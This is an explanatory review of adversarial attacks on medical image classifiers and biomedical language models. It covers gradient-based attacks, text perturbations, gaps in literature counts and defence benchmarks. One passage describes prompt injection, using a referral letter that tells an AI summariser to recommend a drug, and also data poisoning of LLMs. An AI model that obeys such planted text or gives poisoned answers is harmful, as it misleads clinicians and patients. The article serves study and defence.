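# Adversarial robustness of biomedical language models: why testing has lagged behind medical imaging, and what the evidence shows

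## What is adversarial robustness in medical images and medical text?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its input. In medicine, it matters for models that analyze images, such as X-rays and photographs of skin, and for models that process text, such as research papers, patients' questions and clinical notes (the free text that health workers write in a patient's record). Using computers to process such text is called biomedical natural language processing, or biomedical NLP. From about 2018, the field relied on BERT-type language models, which researchers train further ("fine-tune") to label or compare text. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, answer questions and follow instructions, came later.

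An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, although the correct answer has not changed. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a benign mole, which an image classifier labelled benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to see, the same classifier labelled the mole malignant with 100% confidence. They had computed the pattern to cause this error, and such noise would almost never arise by accident.

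The idea of adversarial examples began with text. Finlayson and colleagues date its first formal description to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers got past e-mail filters by adding innocent words or replacing suspicious ones with synonyms. Adversarial research on deep neural networks, which include most current medical models, started with images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples.

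### The attacker and the budget

Whether a model is robust depends on who is attacking it and how. A threat model describes these conditions, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack), such as a benign label for a malignant mole. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, including the numerical parameters learned in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker only sends inputs and observes outputs, which may be confidence scores or just the final label. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do, but white-box attacks are the stricter test, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less. An attacker without access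 to the internals can also build a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting examples on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues describe this kind of transfer as an established method.

The attacker's capabilities also need a limit, called the perturbation budget, because an attacker who could replace the whole image would always succeed and the test would prove nothing. If x is the original input, x' the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, the attacker must keep D(x, x') ≤ ε. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, so ε caps how much each pixel's value may change. The budget rests on the assumption that a change this small leaves the image's true class the same. The requirement that the correct answer stay the same after the alteration is called label preservation.

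With a budget in place, Carlini and colleagues can give robustness a precise definition. For each test input, find the permitted alteration that produces the largest error, then average those worst cases over all inputs:

average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x'), y) over all x' with D(x, x') < ε ]

Here f is the model, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Researchers usually can't compute the maximum exactly, so they run attacks to approximate it. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

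### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest well-known attack on images comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is a white-box attack and takes one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the list of pixel values, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to those values. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function replaces each rate with +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss, or −1 if darkening it does. Multiplying by ε sets the change in every pixel to the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss. Ordinary training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise it.

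Suppose ε = 8/255. Digital images commonly store each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and software often divides these numbers by 255 before passing the image to a model. An ε of 8/255 therefore lets each pixel change by at most eight levels. The gradients in this example are invented.

| Pixel | Original level | Gradient | Sign | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | +0.30 | +1 | 128 |
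| B | 64 | −0.02 | −1 | 56 |
| C | 200 | −1.10 | −1 | 192 |
| D | 251 | +0.04 | +1 | 255 |

On the 0-to-1 scale, pixel A goes from 0.471 to 0.502. Pixels B and C move equally far, although the gradient at C is 55 times as large, because the budget applies to each pixel separately and the attacker gains nothing by using less than all of it. Pixel D would reach 259, but the maximum is 255, so the software clips it to 255. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, includes this clipping as an option. It also notes that a larger ε makes the attack more likely to fool the model but easier for a person to see.

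Multiplying each gradient by the change in its pixel and adding the results gives the approximate rise in the loss, here about 0.045. This is very little, but the attack works because real images have far more than four pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average size of m, the attack shifts the sum by ε · m · n, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01, an ε of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 47. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by about 0.12, because its effects mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to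 apply.

Projected gradient descent, a later attack, repeats the step many times and brings the image back within the budget after each one. It is slower but usually causes worse errors.

The same calculation also provides a defence. In adversarial training, developers train the model on both the original inputs and altered copies that keep the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two equal weight and kept generating new altered examples against the current version of the model. On images of handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model's remaining errors still had high confidence scores. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the few defences that have remained effective, but note that it takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

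### What changes when the input is text

The fast gradient sign method does not carry over directly to text, because pixel values are effectively continuous while text consists of separate symbols. A pixel value can change from 120 to 121, but there is no equivalent small change from "warfarin" to another word. *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives this difference as the main obstacle to moving attacks from images to language. Readers can also see any edit to a text, so researchers accept visible changes as long as a person would still understand the text and give the same answer. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) cites evidence that people cope well with misspellings and synonyms.

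What counts as the same answer depends on the job the model is doing. Six tasks account for most of the work on biomedical text:

- **Named entity recognition:** find the words that name a disease, chemical or other medical item, and mark where each name begins and ends.
- **Sentence similarity:** score how close two sentences are in meaning, for example from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent).
- **Inference:** decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.
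- **Relation classification:** name the relationship between two items in a text, such as a treatment and a disease.
- **Diagnosis coding:** assign to a clinical note the standard codes that hospitals use for records and billing.
- **Question answering:** answer a medical question, either from a supplied text or from what the model learned in training.

A test sentence from *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2020) shows how the common edits work: "Two mothers with heart valve prosthesis were treated with warfarin during pregnancy." Warfarin prevents blood clots.

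The first edit is a spelling change. Araujo and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters, which turned "warfarin" into "warafrin", or replaced a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, which gave "warfsrin". The test is fair only if a reader can still tell which word was meant and the misspelling does not produce a different medical term, as when changing one letter turns "ileum", part of the small intestine, into "ilium", part of the hip bone.

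A synonym change, such as turning "heart valve prosthesis" into "prosthetic heart valve", must preserve the medical meaning at the level of detail the task requires. Araujo and colleagues drew their synonyms automatically from a medical vocabulary, which for this sentence produced "potassium warfarin", the name of one particular salt of the drug. The answer to whether the women received an anti-clotting drug is still yes. In named entity recognition, however, the name to be marked is now two words long, so the answer key has to change. Finlayson and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which rewording a note lowers a patient's computed risk of opioid abuse. Changing "back pain" to "lumbago" is harmless, but the rewording also changes "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence". Diagnosis coding systems have separate codes for these two, so a coding model would be right to change its output.

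The third edit keeps the original words and adds an irrelevant sentence, such as "The clinic moved to a new building that year." Moradi and Samwald trace this method to a 2017 study of reading comprehension, the first to attack neural networks that process text. The added sentence must not affect the correct answer, so whether it qualifies depends on the task. "Both mothers also had diabetes" would not affect the answer to a question about which drug they took, but it would affect diagnosis coding because it introduces a diagnosis. In sentence similarity, even the line about the clinic may not qualify, because adding it to one sentence of a pair makes the two less alike, and a lower score could be correct.

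*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorts the conditions for a fair adversarial example in text into four groups. The edit should preserve meaning, keep the grammar intact, leave enough of the original characters in place, and not look suspicious to a reader. The conditions that apply depend on the setting. A typing error, for example, may still be a fair test for clinical notes, where such errors already occur.

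### Adversarial and natural robustness

Natural robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs vary in ordinary ways that nobody designed to cause errors, for example because of a different scanner or a hurried typist. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* describes a model that learns to detect lymphoma in dogs from samples taken at a referral centre and is then used in rural practices, where the equipment, staff and frequency of the disease all differ. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) separate unintentional disturbances of the input from deliberate alterations meant to change a prediction.

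A misspelled word can be a random error or an attack, depending on how it got there. Testing with random errors measures how a model does on average, whereas an attacker looks for the error that does the most damage. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

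By this standard, some tests called "adversarial" are closer to tests of natural robustness. Araujo and colleagues swapped letters at random, without consulting the model, so their scores show the effect of heavy misspelling and probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) define adversarial robustness more broadly, to include accidental manipulation of data. They add that the distinction between adversarial and natural robustness has become harder to draw for large general-purpose models because people use them in so many ways.

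Work on LLMs has also broadened the meaning of "adversarial". An LLM takes in instructions, questions and supporting documents as one stretch of text, so an attacker can manipulate more than the spelling of a sentence. Much of the newer research uses misleading context, such as a false statement about the patient's history or a distracting detail in the question. In 2026, for example, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* used the term "adversarial audit" for tests built from a standard set of medical examination questions, which the models first had to answer in their original form.

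Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A referral letter might contain a line telling any AI system that summarises it to recommend a certain drug. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, and a limit on the number of altered characters would be irrelevant. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model's training data, or the documents it looks up, so that the model later makes errors. A doctor may then type an ordinary, unaltered question and still get the answer the attacker intended.

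## How large is the research gap, and how reliable are the counts?

Medical imaging has more adversarial research than biomedical text, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers a reviewer counts. Balendran and colleagues reported the starkest difference in their review of research on robustness in machine learning for health care. About 90% of the adversarial work they found used deep learning on images, and only one study used clinical notes. A survey of security research suggests a much smaller gap.

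### Thirty-seven to one

Balendran and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without pooling their results. Their search returned 8,585 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 729 papers in full and kept 274. Some papers covered several diseases, models or types of data, so the reviewers divided them into 526 combinations of medical specialty, model type, data type and robustness concept. The eight robustness concepts included missing data, wrong labels in the training set, a change of hospital or patient population, and adversarial attacks.

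The reviewers gave the adversarial work as a percentage of each data type. Multiplying these percentages by the totals gives approximate numbers:

| Data type | All combinations | Share on adversarial attacks | Adversarial combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 167 | 22% | about 37 |
| Physiological signals, such as heart tracings | 41 | 7% | about 3 |
| Clinical notes | not given | not given | 1 (a single study) |

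These add up to 41, and 37 out of 41 is 90%, which matches the published figure. The breakdown by model type is also consistent with a total of 41. Adversarial attacks appeared only with deep learning models, where they accounted for 15% of the 269 combinations, and 41 out of 269 rounds to 15%.

The ratio of 37 to one, however, compares combinations with a single study. A paper that attacked classifiers of both skin photographs and chest X-rays would count as two combinations, so the number of image papers is probably below 37. Adversarial work was also a minority of the imaging work, where 78% of the combinations dealt with some other kind of robustness. Across all data types, adversarial attacks made up about 8% of the combinations, compared with 27% for accidental disturbances of the input.

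The only study of clinical notes is *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* (2019), by Wang, Wang, Chen and Chen. They altered the notes by substituting medical concepts, replacing words and removing adverbs.

### Studies outside the count

Balendran and colleagues ran their search on 1 March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, so their count describes the period of BERT-type models and covers almost no work on LLMs. In October 2024 they ran another search, for studies of foundation models (large models, including LLMs, that developers adapt to many tasks). They found two that seemed eligible, both from after the original search. More have followed, including *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a 2025 paper whose experiments used 1,200 patient notes.

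The eligibility rules also affected the count. The reviewers accepted only models for decision support, meaning diagnosis, prognosis or treatment recommendation. That includes a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, but not a model that finds drug names in research papers or scores the similarity of two sentences. The excluded tasks make up much of biomedical NLP, so this rule probably removed a larger share of the text research than of the image research.

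The reviewers also excluded papers that only proposed a new way of making adversarial examples. That rule applied to both fields, and it is unclear which field lost more papers. They searched mainly for the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and acknowledge that terms such as "vulnerability" or "resilience" might have turned up different studies.

At least five studies of adversarial biomedical text appeared before March 2023 and seem to be missing from the count, since the reconstruction above leaves almost no room for them. Two are the papers by Araujo and colleagues and by Moradi and Samwald, which tested the kinds of task that the decision-support rule excludes. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy research on health care AI, cite three more:

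- Raja and Tuwani (2020) used typing errors to attack a model that assigns diagnosis codes. Coding is an administrative task, so the decision-support rule probably excluded this paper too.
- Mondal (2021) proposed a way of making adversarial examples by replacing biomedical names with synonyms. The rule on papers that only propose an attack may explain its absence.
- Wenjie Wang and colleagues (2020) developed a method for detecting adversarial examples in clinical summaries.

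The last paper's absence is harder to explain, because it presents a defence and deals with patient records. It appeared at a workshop on clinical NLP, so the databases the reviewers chose may not have included it.

### Where the reviewers searched

Much research on natural language processing (NLP) appears at computational linguistics conferences, whose main archive is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) Anthology. According to *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (2020), the Anthology held about 50,000 articles by June 2019 and was the largest single source of NLP research.

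Balendran and colleagues did not list it among their sources. They searched PubMed (an index of biomedical research), IEEE Xplore (the digital library of an engineering society) and Web of Science (a selective index covering all disciplines). They also took the first 200 results from Google Scholar and hand-searched several machine-learning conferences and workshops, but they named none in computational linguistics. The one study of clinical notes they found came from an IEEE conference.

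Web of Science is known to be incomplete. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues compared how many citations to 2,515 highly cited papers from 2006 were covered by each of six databases (*Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*, 2020). In engineering and computer science, Web of Science covered 48% of the citations and Google Scholar covered 88%.

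Web of Science's coverage was little better in health and medicine, where it found 51% of citations and Google Scholar found 85%, so text research was not necessarily undercounted more than imaging research. If Web of Science missed about half of both literatures, the totals could be far too low and the ratio still roughly right. The imbalance is more likely to come from the other two databases. PubMed fills some of the gap for medical journals and IEEE Xplore for engineering conferences, where much imaging research appears, but neither specialises in computational linguistics.

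Searching the ACL Anthology directly might have given Balendran and colleagues only a handful of extra papers, though. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses*, a review of text processing on hospital databases, identified 1,353 records, of which 1,266 came from Google Scholar, 82 from PubMed and 5 from the ACL Anthology. The reviewers kept 194 after screening. Their review covered a different topic, so its counts are only indirect evidence.

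Adding the five missing text studies would raise their total from one to six and lower the ratio of imaging to text studies from 37:1 to about 6:1. That comparison would still undercount imaging studies, because looser inclusion rules and wider searches would add more of them too.

### Claims to be first

Researchers who tested biomedical text also had trouble finding one another's work. In April 2020, Araujo and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had evaluated the language models then used for biomedical tasks under adversarial attack. They did not cite the 2019 study of clinical notes, though their statement may still be correct if it applies only to BERT-type models.

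Moradi and Samwald went further in November 2021, writing in their introduction that "no study has so far explored the robustness of biomedical NLP models". A few pages later they acknowledged that a few studies had done so and cited two: the detection method by Wenjie Wang and colleagues, and a 2018 attack on a model that predicts outcomes from the measurements in medical records. They also described their paper as the first to investigate adversarial training for biomedical text, but Araujo and colleagues had tried it 19 months earlier on named entity recognition and sentence similarity.

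Moradi and Samwald's paper does not cite Araujo and colleagues, the 2019 study of notes, Raja and Tuwani, or Mondal. Authors have a reason to present their work as new, and one missed citation could be an oversight, but four omissions matter more when the whole literature was perhaps half a dozen papers. Those papers had come out as preprints, at a bioinformatics conference and at computational linguistics meetings, and no single community would have followed all of these. If specialists overlooked them, a general review of robustness in health care could easily omit them too.

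The scattering also made the evidence harder to combine. Araujo and colleagues used two datasets, one for named entity recognition and one for sentence similarity. Moradi and Samwald used five others. Both groups tested sentence similarity, but with different sentences and attacks, so readers can't compare their scores to see whether one model was more robust than another.

### A security survey with a smaller gap

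Chang and colleagues, who approached the subject from computer security, first read through 3,162 articles from major medical journals to see where medicine uses AI. They then collected 101 papers on attacks and defences from the previous ten years, using security conferences, AI conferences, Google Scholar and arXiv. They describe a small field with roughly 10 to 20 publications a year. Of the studies, 41.1% concerned image diagnosis and 43.8% concerned adversarial examples. Another 8.2% concerned availability attacks, which aim to make a system useless rather than cause a particular error.

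None of these three percentages can be a share of 101 papers. For example, 41 papers would be 40.6%, and 42 would be 41.6%. The only total up to 101 that fits all three percentages is 73, which gives 30, 32 and 6 papers. The survey's appendix lists the number of papers from each venue, which add up to 101, but it does not explain why the percentages fit a total of 73.

The percentages may cover only the papers on attacks and leave out those only on defences. The survey's table of attacks lists six papers on availability, the number this explanation requires. But 73 is also the number of papers that came from Google Scholar and arXiv together (46 and 27), so it is unclear which group the percentages cover. A fourth figure, 2% for research on predicting disease risk, fits two papers out of 101 and cannot be a share of 73. Chang and colleagues therefore seem to have used two different totals,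 and the 41.1% is not a share of all the papers they collected.

The papers that the survey cites are more informative than its percentages. Those on adversarial examples include at least 11 on medical images and six on text, a ratio of about two to one, far below the 37 to one in the scoping review. A reader could easily miss the text papers because Chang and colleagues sorted research by medical use rather than by data type. Their table of attacks has one entry on adversarial examples for clinical summaries and one for diagnosis coding. The discussion of summaries cites two more papers. The other two, Mondal's paper and a study of drug reviews, appear under the prediction of treatment effects.

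Chang and colleagues conclude that research on diagnostic systems has been extensive "particularly when the data modality involves images and texts", and they see larger gaps in structured patient measurements and population health. However, of the 32 entries in their list of defences, 16 concern medical images and none concerns clinical summaries or coding. Wenjie Wang and colleagues' detection method would belong in that list, but it appears only in the survey's discussion of attacks.

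The two-to-one ratio also has weaknesses. Chang and colleagues wanted to classify the research by type of attack, which required only a few examples of each. They reviewed only the first ten pages of about 19,000 Google Scholar results. That cutoff excludes more papers from a large literature than from a small one, so the survey probably understates imaging's lead. However, the venues they searched by name include a computer vision conference but none in computational linguistics, which biases the count against text research.

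### Counts for large language models

For LLMs, the most recent count comes from Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*. They started with 25,156 records and kept 247 studies that had tested at least one LLM on a health care task and reported a numerical result. They then sorted the measurements into categories based on Japanese government guidelines for AI:

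| What the studies measured | Studies (of 247) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 143 | 57.9% |
| Fairness and inclusiveness | 93 | 37.7% |
| Robustness | 17 | 6.9% |
| Privacy protection | 2 | 0.8% |
| Security | 0 | 0% |

The 17 studies of robustness are not all adversarial tests, because Matsuoka and colleagues assigned a measurement to this category if it involved robustness, consistency, coherence or redundancy. A study could qualify by asking a chatbot the same question twice, in the same words, and comparing the answers. The count can also miss adversarial tests, because the reviewers filed measurements of "misuse" under the prevention of misinformation and "harm" under the control of harmful information. An attack that led a model to give dangerous advice might have ended up in either category.

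The sorting adds further uncertainty because an LLM, GPT-5 mini, assigned the categories. The reviewers checked its work with an automated test of internal consistency but did not compare it with human judgement. They warn that errors are most likely in the rarest categories, which include robustness and security. They also excluded records without a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give their articles. This may have removed relevant papers, since some machine-learning conferences do not issue DOIs.

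The zero for security means that none of the 247 studies reported a number that fitted the category. Matsuoka and colleagues note that it does not mean the models were insecure. It also does not mean that nobody had attacked a medical LLM. The survey by Chang and colleagues shows that research on attacks often appears at security and AI conferences, where authors may not describe their work as an evaluation of a health care tool.

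The review appeared in August 2026, but its search dates from 15 January 2025, when the field was growing very fast. Of the 761 articles from which the reviewers extracted data before making their final selection, 160 came from 2023 and 557 from 2024. The count is therefore a poor guide to research since early 2025. The 6.9% robustness share also doesn't show that LLM researchers paid less attention to robustness than imaging researchers did, because no review has applied the same categories to image models.

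### Number of papers and share of research

A field can have few papers on adversarial robustness because its researchers neglect the subject or because the field is small. Telling these apart requires knowing the total amount of research in each field as well as the number of adversarial papers.

In Balendran and colleagues' counts, about 37 of the 167 robustness combinations for images, or 22%, involved attacks. They give no equivalent figure for text, which had no category of its own. Hospital discharge summaries were grouped under "other" with voice recordings and measurements of how people walk, for a total of 33 combinations. If five of these involved text, the single adversarial study would make up 20% of robustness research on text, almost the same share as in imaging. If 25 did, the share would be 4%.

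Even the 22% for images is a share of robustness research, not of all machine-learning research on medical images. A proper comparison would need total counts of machine-learning papers on medical images and on medical text, made in the same way, and none of these reviews reports both. Balendran and colleagues attribute the main gaps in their data to a general shortage of machine-learning research on the less studied types of data. If that is true of text, the small number of adversarial studies may reflect the size of the field more than a lack of interest in attacks.

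For a hospital choosing a model, the number of adversarial studies matters more than their share of the research. In early 2023, a hospital considering a diagnosis-coding model would have found one adversarial study of that task among the papers Chang and colleagues collected, and knowing that coding was a small field would have been little help.

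## What has research on medical images tested and found?

By early 2023, there was much more evidence on chest X-ray classifiers than on biomedical language models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) listed 16 peer-reviewed adversarial studies of chest X-rays, all from 2018 to 2021. The research started in April 2018, when two groups released preprints.

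### The first attacks

One of the two preprints used adversarial examples to compare models that performed similarly on ordinary test images. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) trained three networks to sort skin photographs into ten types of lesion, using a library of 1,300 images. InceptionV4 and MobileNet had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered photographs, 81.0% and 80.0%, but averaged 63.3% and 56.4% across three kinds of attack. InceptionV3 had the lowest accuracy on unaltered photographs, 71.0%, but lost only 7 points under attack and was then more accurate than the other two.

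The group also tested three networks that outline structures in brain scans, a task called segmentation. The score, from 0 to 1, measured the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one. Two of the networks, U-Net and DenseNet, scored 0.86 on unaltered scans, but attacks lowered U-Net's score to 0.45 and DenseNet's to 0.67. Random noise that changed the scans by a similar amount lowered the scores much less, to 0.76 for U-Net and 0.85 for DenseNet.

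The other preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), focused more on security. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built classifiers for three well-known tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. They attacked each classifier with faint noise, generated using projected gradient descent, and with a visible patch on the image. For the black-box versions, they created the attack images using a separately trained model of the same design.

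| Images | Retina: accuracy | Chest X-ray: accuracy | Skin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each task had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0% means the attack reversed every correct answer. The ordinary patch was a control made from a real medical image that the classifier had labelled with high confidence. It reduced accuracy far less, so the adversarial patches did not work merely by covering part of the image.

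Finlayson and colleagues also described fraud as a motive for attacks. They cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and imagined an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could get that confirmation by adding noise to borderline photographs, where a human reviewer would struggle to prove the diagnosis wrong. They wrote that similar arguments applied to billing codes and medical text, but tested only images. Their 2019 article in *Science* brought the subject to many more readers.

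### Small changes that are easy to detect

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked classifiers for the same three tasks by changing each pixel by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. Projected gradient descent still reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0% on retinal images, from 94.0% to 0% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on skin photographs. The one-step fast gradient sign method was weaker on skin photographs, reducing accuracy to 30.0%.

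Even changing each pixel by at most 0.3 of a level on the 0-to-255 scale cut accuracy on chest X-rays to 0.6% with two possible diagnoses and to 0.1% with four. Changes that small would probably disappear in an ordinary image file, which rounds each pixel to a whole level, so an attacker would have to feed the unrounded values directly to the model.

From these results, Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which they cite as requiring a perturbation of more than 8/255. However, that figure comes from targeted attacks, while their own attacks were untargeted, which makes them easier. Some of the eightfold difference is therefore due to the attacker's goal rather than the type of image.

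Ma and colleagues propose two causes for the vulnerability. The first is the texture of biological tissue. They mapped the pixels where small changes most affected the model's loss. In some medical images, these pixels covered a much larger area than in everyday photographs, including parts irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more places to make an effective change. They consider this only a partial explanation, since everyday photographs can have complex textures too.

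The second cause, which Ma and colleagues consider more important, is that the networks are too large for the task. Developers usually take a network designed to recognise a thousand kinds of object and retrain it to separate two or three diagnoses. The unneeded capacity can make the loss rise steeply around each image, so that a tiny change to the image changes the answer. Ma and colleagues plotted the loss around several images and found steep slopes for the medical ones and nearly flat ground for the others. The plots support the claim that the loss is steep but do not show that network size causes it. Comparing large and small networks on the same task would be a better test, and Paschali and colleagues' results count against the explanation, because MobileNet, by far the most compact of their three skin classifiers, lost the most accuracy.

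The altered images were also easy to detect. One detector measured how closely the network's internal representation of an image resembled those of training images from the same class. Its AUC exceeded 99% for every combination of attack and task. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered image a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing would give 50%. Ma and colleagues report that such detectors often have AUCs below 80% on everyday photographs against some of the same attacks.

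Their explanation is that the network represents a medical image quite simply, with activity concentrated in a small region. The attack changes pixels all over the image and produces activity far from the lesion, which stands out. In an everyday photograph, the network already responds to much of the picture, so the extra activity stands out less. But the attacks were designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both, and these experiments do not measure how well the detector would perform against such an attack.

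### What radiologists noticed in altered mammograms

Like a detector, a radiologist who looks at the image is a safeguard. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier and human readers on altered mammograms. The study used 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. To make the fakes, the researchers trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generators inserted cancerous-looking tissue into negative mammograms and removed it from positive ones.

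The classifier had correctly labelled 363 of the original test images. Altering those images changed the label for 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed the label in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting them changed it in 209 of 319.

Five breast-imaging specialists, with experience ranging from less than a year to 14 years, then judged whether mammograms were real or fake. In the main session they saw 436 images, half of them fake, and each identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. They next studied 100 pairs of real and altered images with the differences marked, then took a second test with 440 new images, in which they identified between 27% and 70% of the fakes. Two readers improved by 14 and 16 points, two hardly changed, and the least experienced reader's score fell from 44% to 27%. One of the two who improved also became worse at recognising real mammograms, dropping from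 65% to 49%.

The readers worked with reduced-resolution images and did not make diagnoses, so the study does not measure how many cancers they would have missed. Zhou and colleagues also changed the images' content on purpose and reversed the correct labels to match, whereas *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) includes in its definition of an adversarial attack that the correct label stays the same. A classifier that reports cancer in an image with a convincing fake tumour is arguably classifying the image correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about forged medical records than about a model's sensitivity to meaningless noise.

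### Shared benchmarks

As the number of studies grew, researchers built common tests. *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* (Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez, 2021) adapted AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, to three-dimensional scans. It applied the adapted version to the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of segmentation tasks. Shared attacks and data let researchers compare different groups' models, which was impossible for the early studies of biomedical text.

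By 2024 the field had several surveys. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also included a benchmark of defences, which compared ordinary training with five versions of adversarial training. The results below are for two-class detection of diabetic eye disease under a projected gradient descent attack at 8/255.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
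|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 25.8% |
| MART | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 21.3% |

Every defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images, by between 9 and 16 points. MART was the most accurate defence under attack and the least accurate without one, but its 49.2% accuracy under attack is no better than a coin toss. The dataset had only 1,200 images, 960 of them used for training, and the undefended model was much less accurate than Finlayson and colleagues' model, which reached 91.0% on a larger retinal dataset. The benchmark is useful for ranking defences, but it provides little evidence of how they would affect a classifier accurate enough for clinical use.

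Ghamizi and colleagues ran a larger evaluation of chest X-ray models, covering three datasets, seven models and 18 possible findings. They measured how often a model's top-ranked finding was still correct after an attack at 1/255. A model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 13.8% on NIH images, 34.4% on CheXpert images and 3.3% on PadChest images. A study that used only one dataset could have reported any of these figures as the model's robustness. However, the comparison doesn't include matching scores for unaltered images, so the attack may not account for all the variation.

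One result also suggests that the attack was too weak. Accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget increased from 0.5/255 to 4/255. A larger budget permits every alteration that a smaller one does, so with a thorough search, increasing the budget should never raise accuracy. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

### Realistic attackers and defences

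The 16 earlier studies that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed were narrower. Each used a single X-ray dataset, and nine tested only one network design. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the model, and only two tested strong defences.

An attacker's access to the model makes a large difference. In Dong and colleagues' tests on retinal images at 1/255, a white-box attack reduced accuracy to 21.3%, while examples transferred from a substitute model reduced it to 47.5%. On skin photographs with three possible diagnoses, the gap was wider at 8/255, with accuracies of 0.4% and 38.5%. But Square Attack, a black-box method that queries the target directly instead of using a substitute, reduced accuracy on the retinal images to 13.3% at 1/255, lower than the white-box result.

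Many researchers also borrowed their attacks from work on everyday photographs. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods ignore the texture of medical images and spread changes over the whole picture, which makes the tampering easier to notice. Their method changes only the lesion area.

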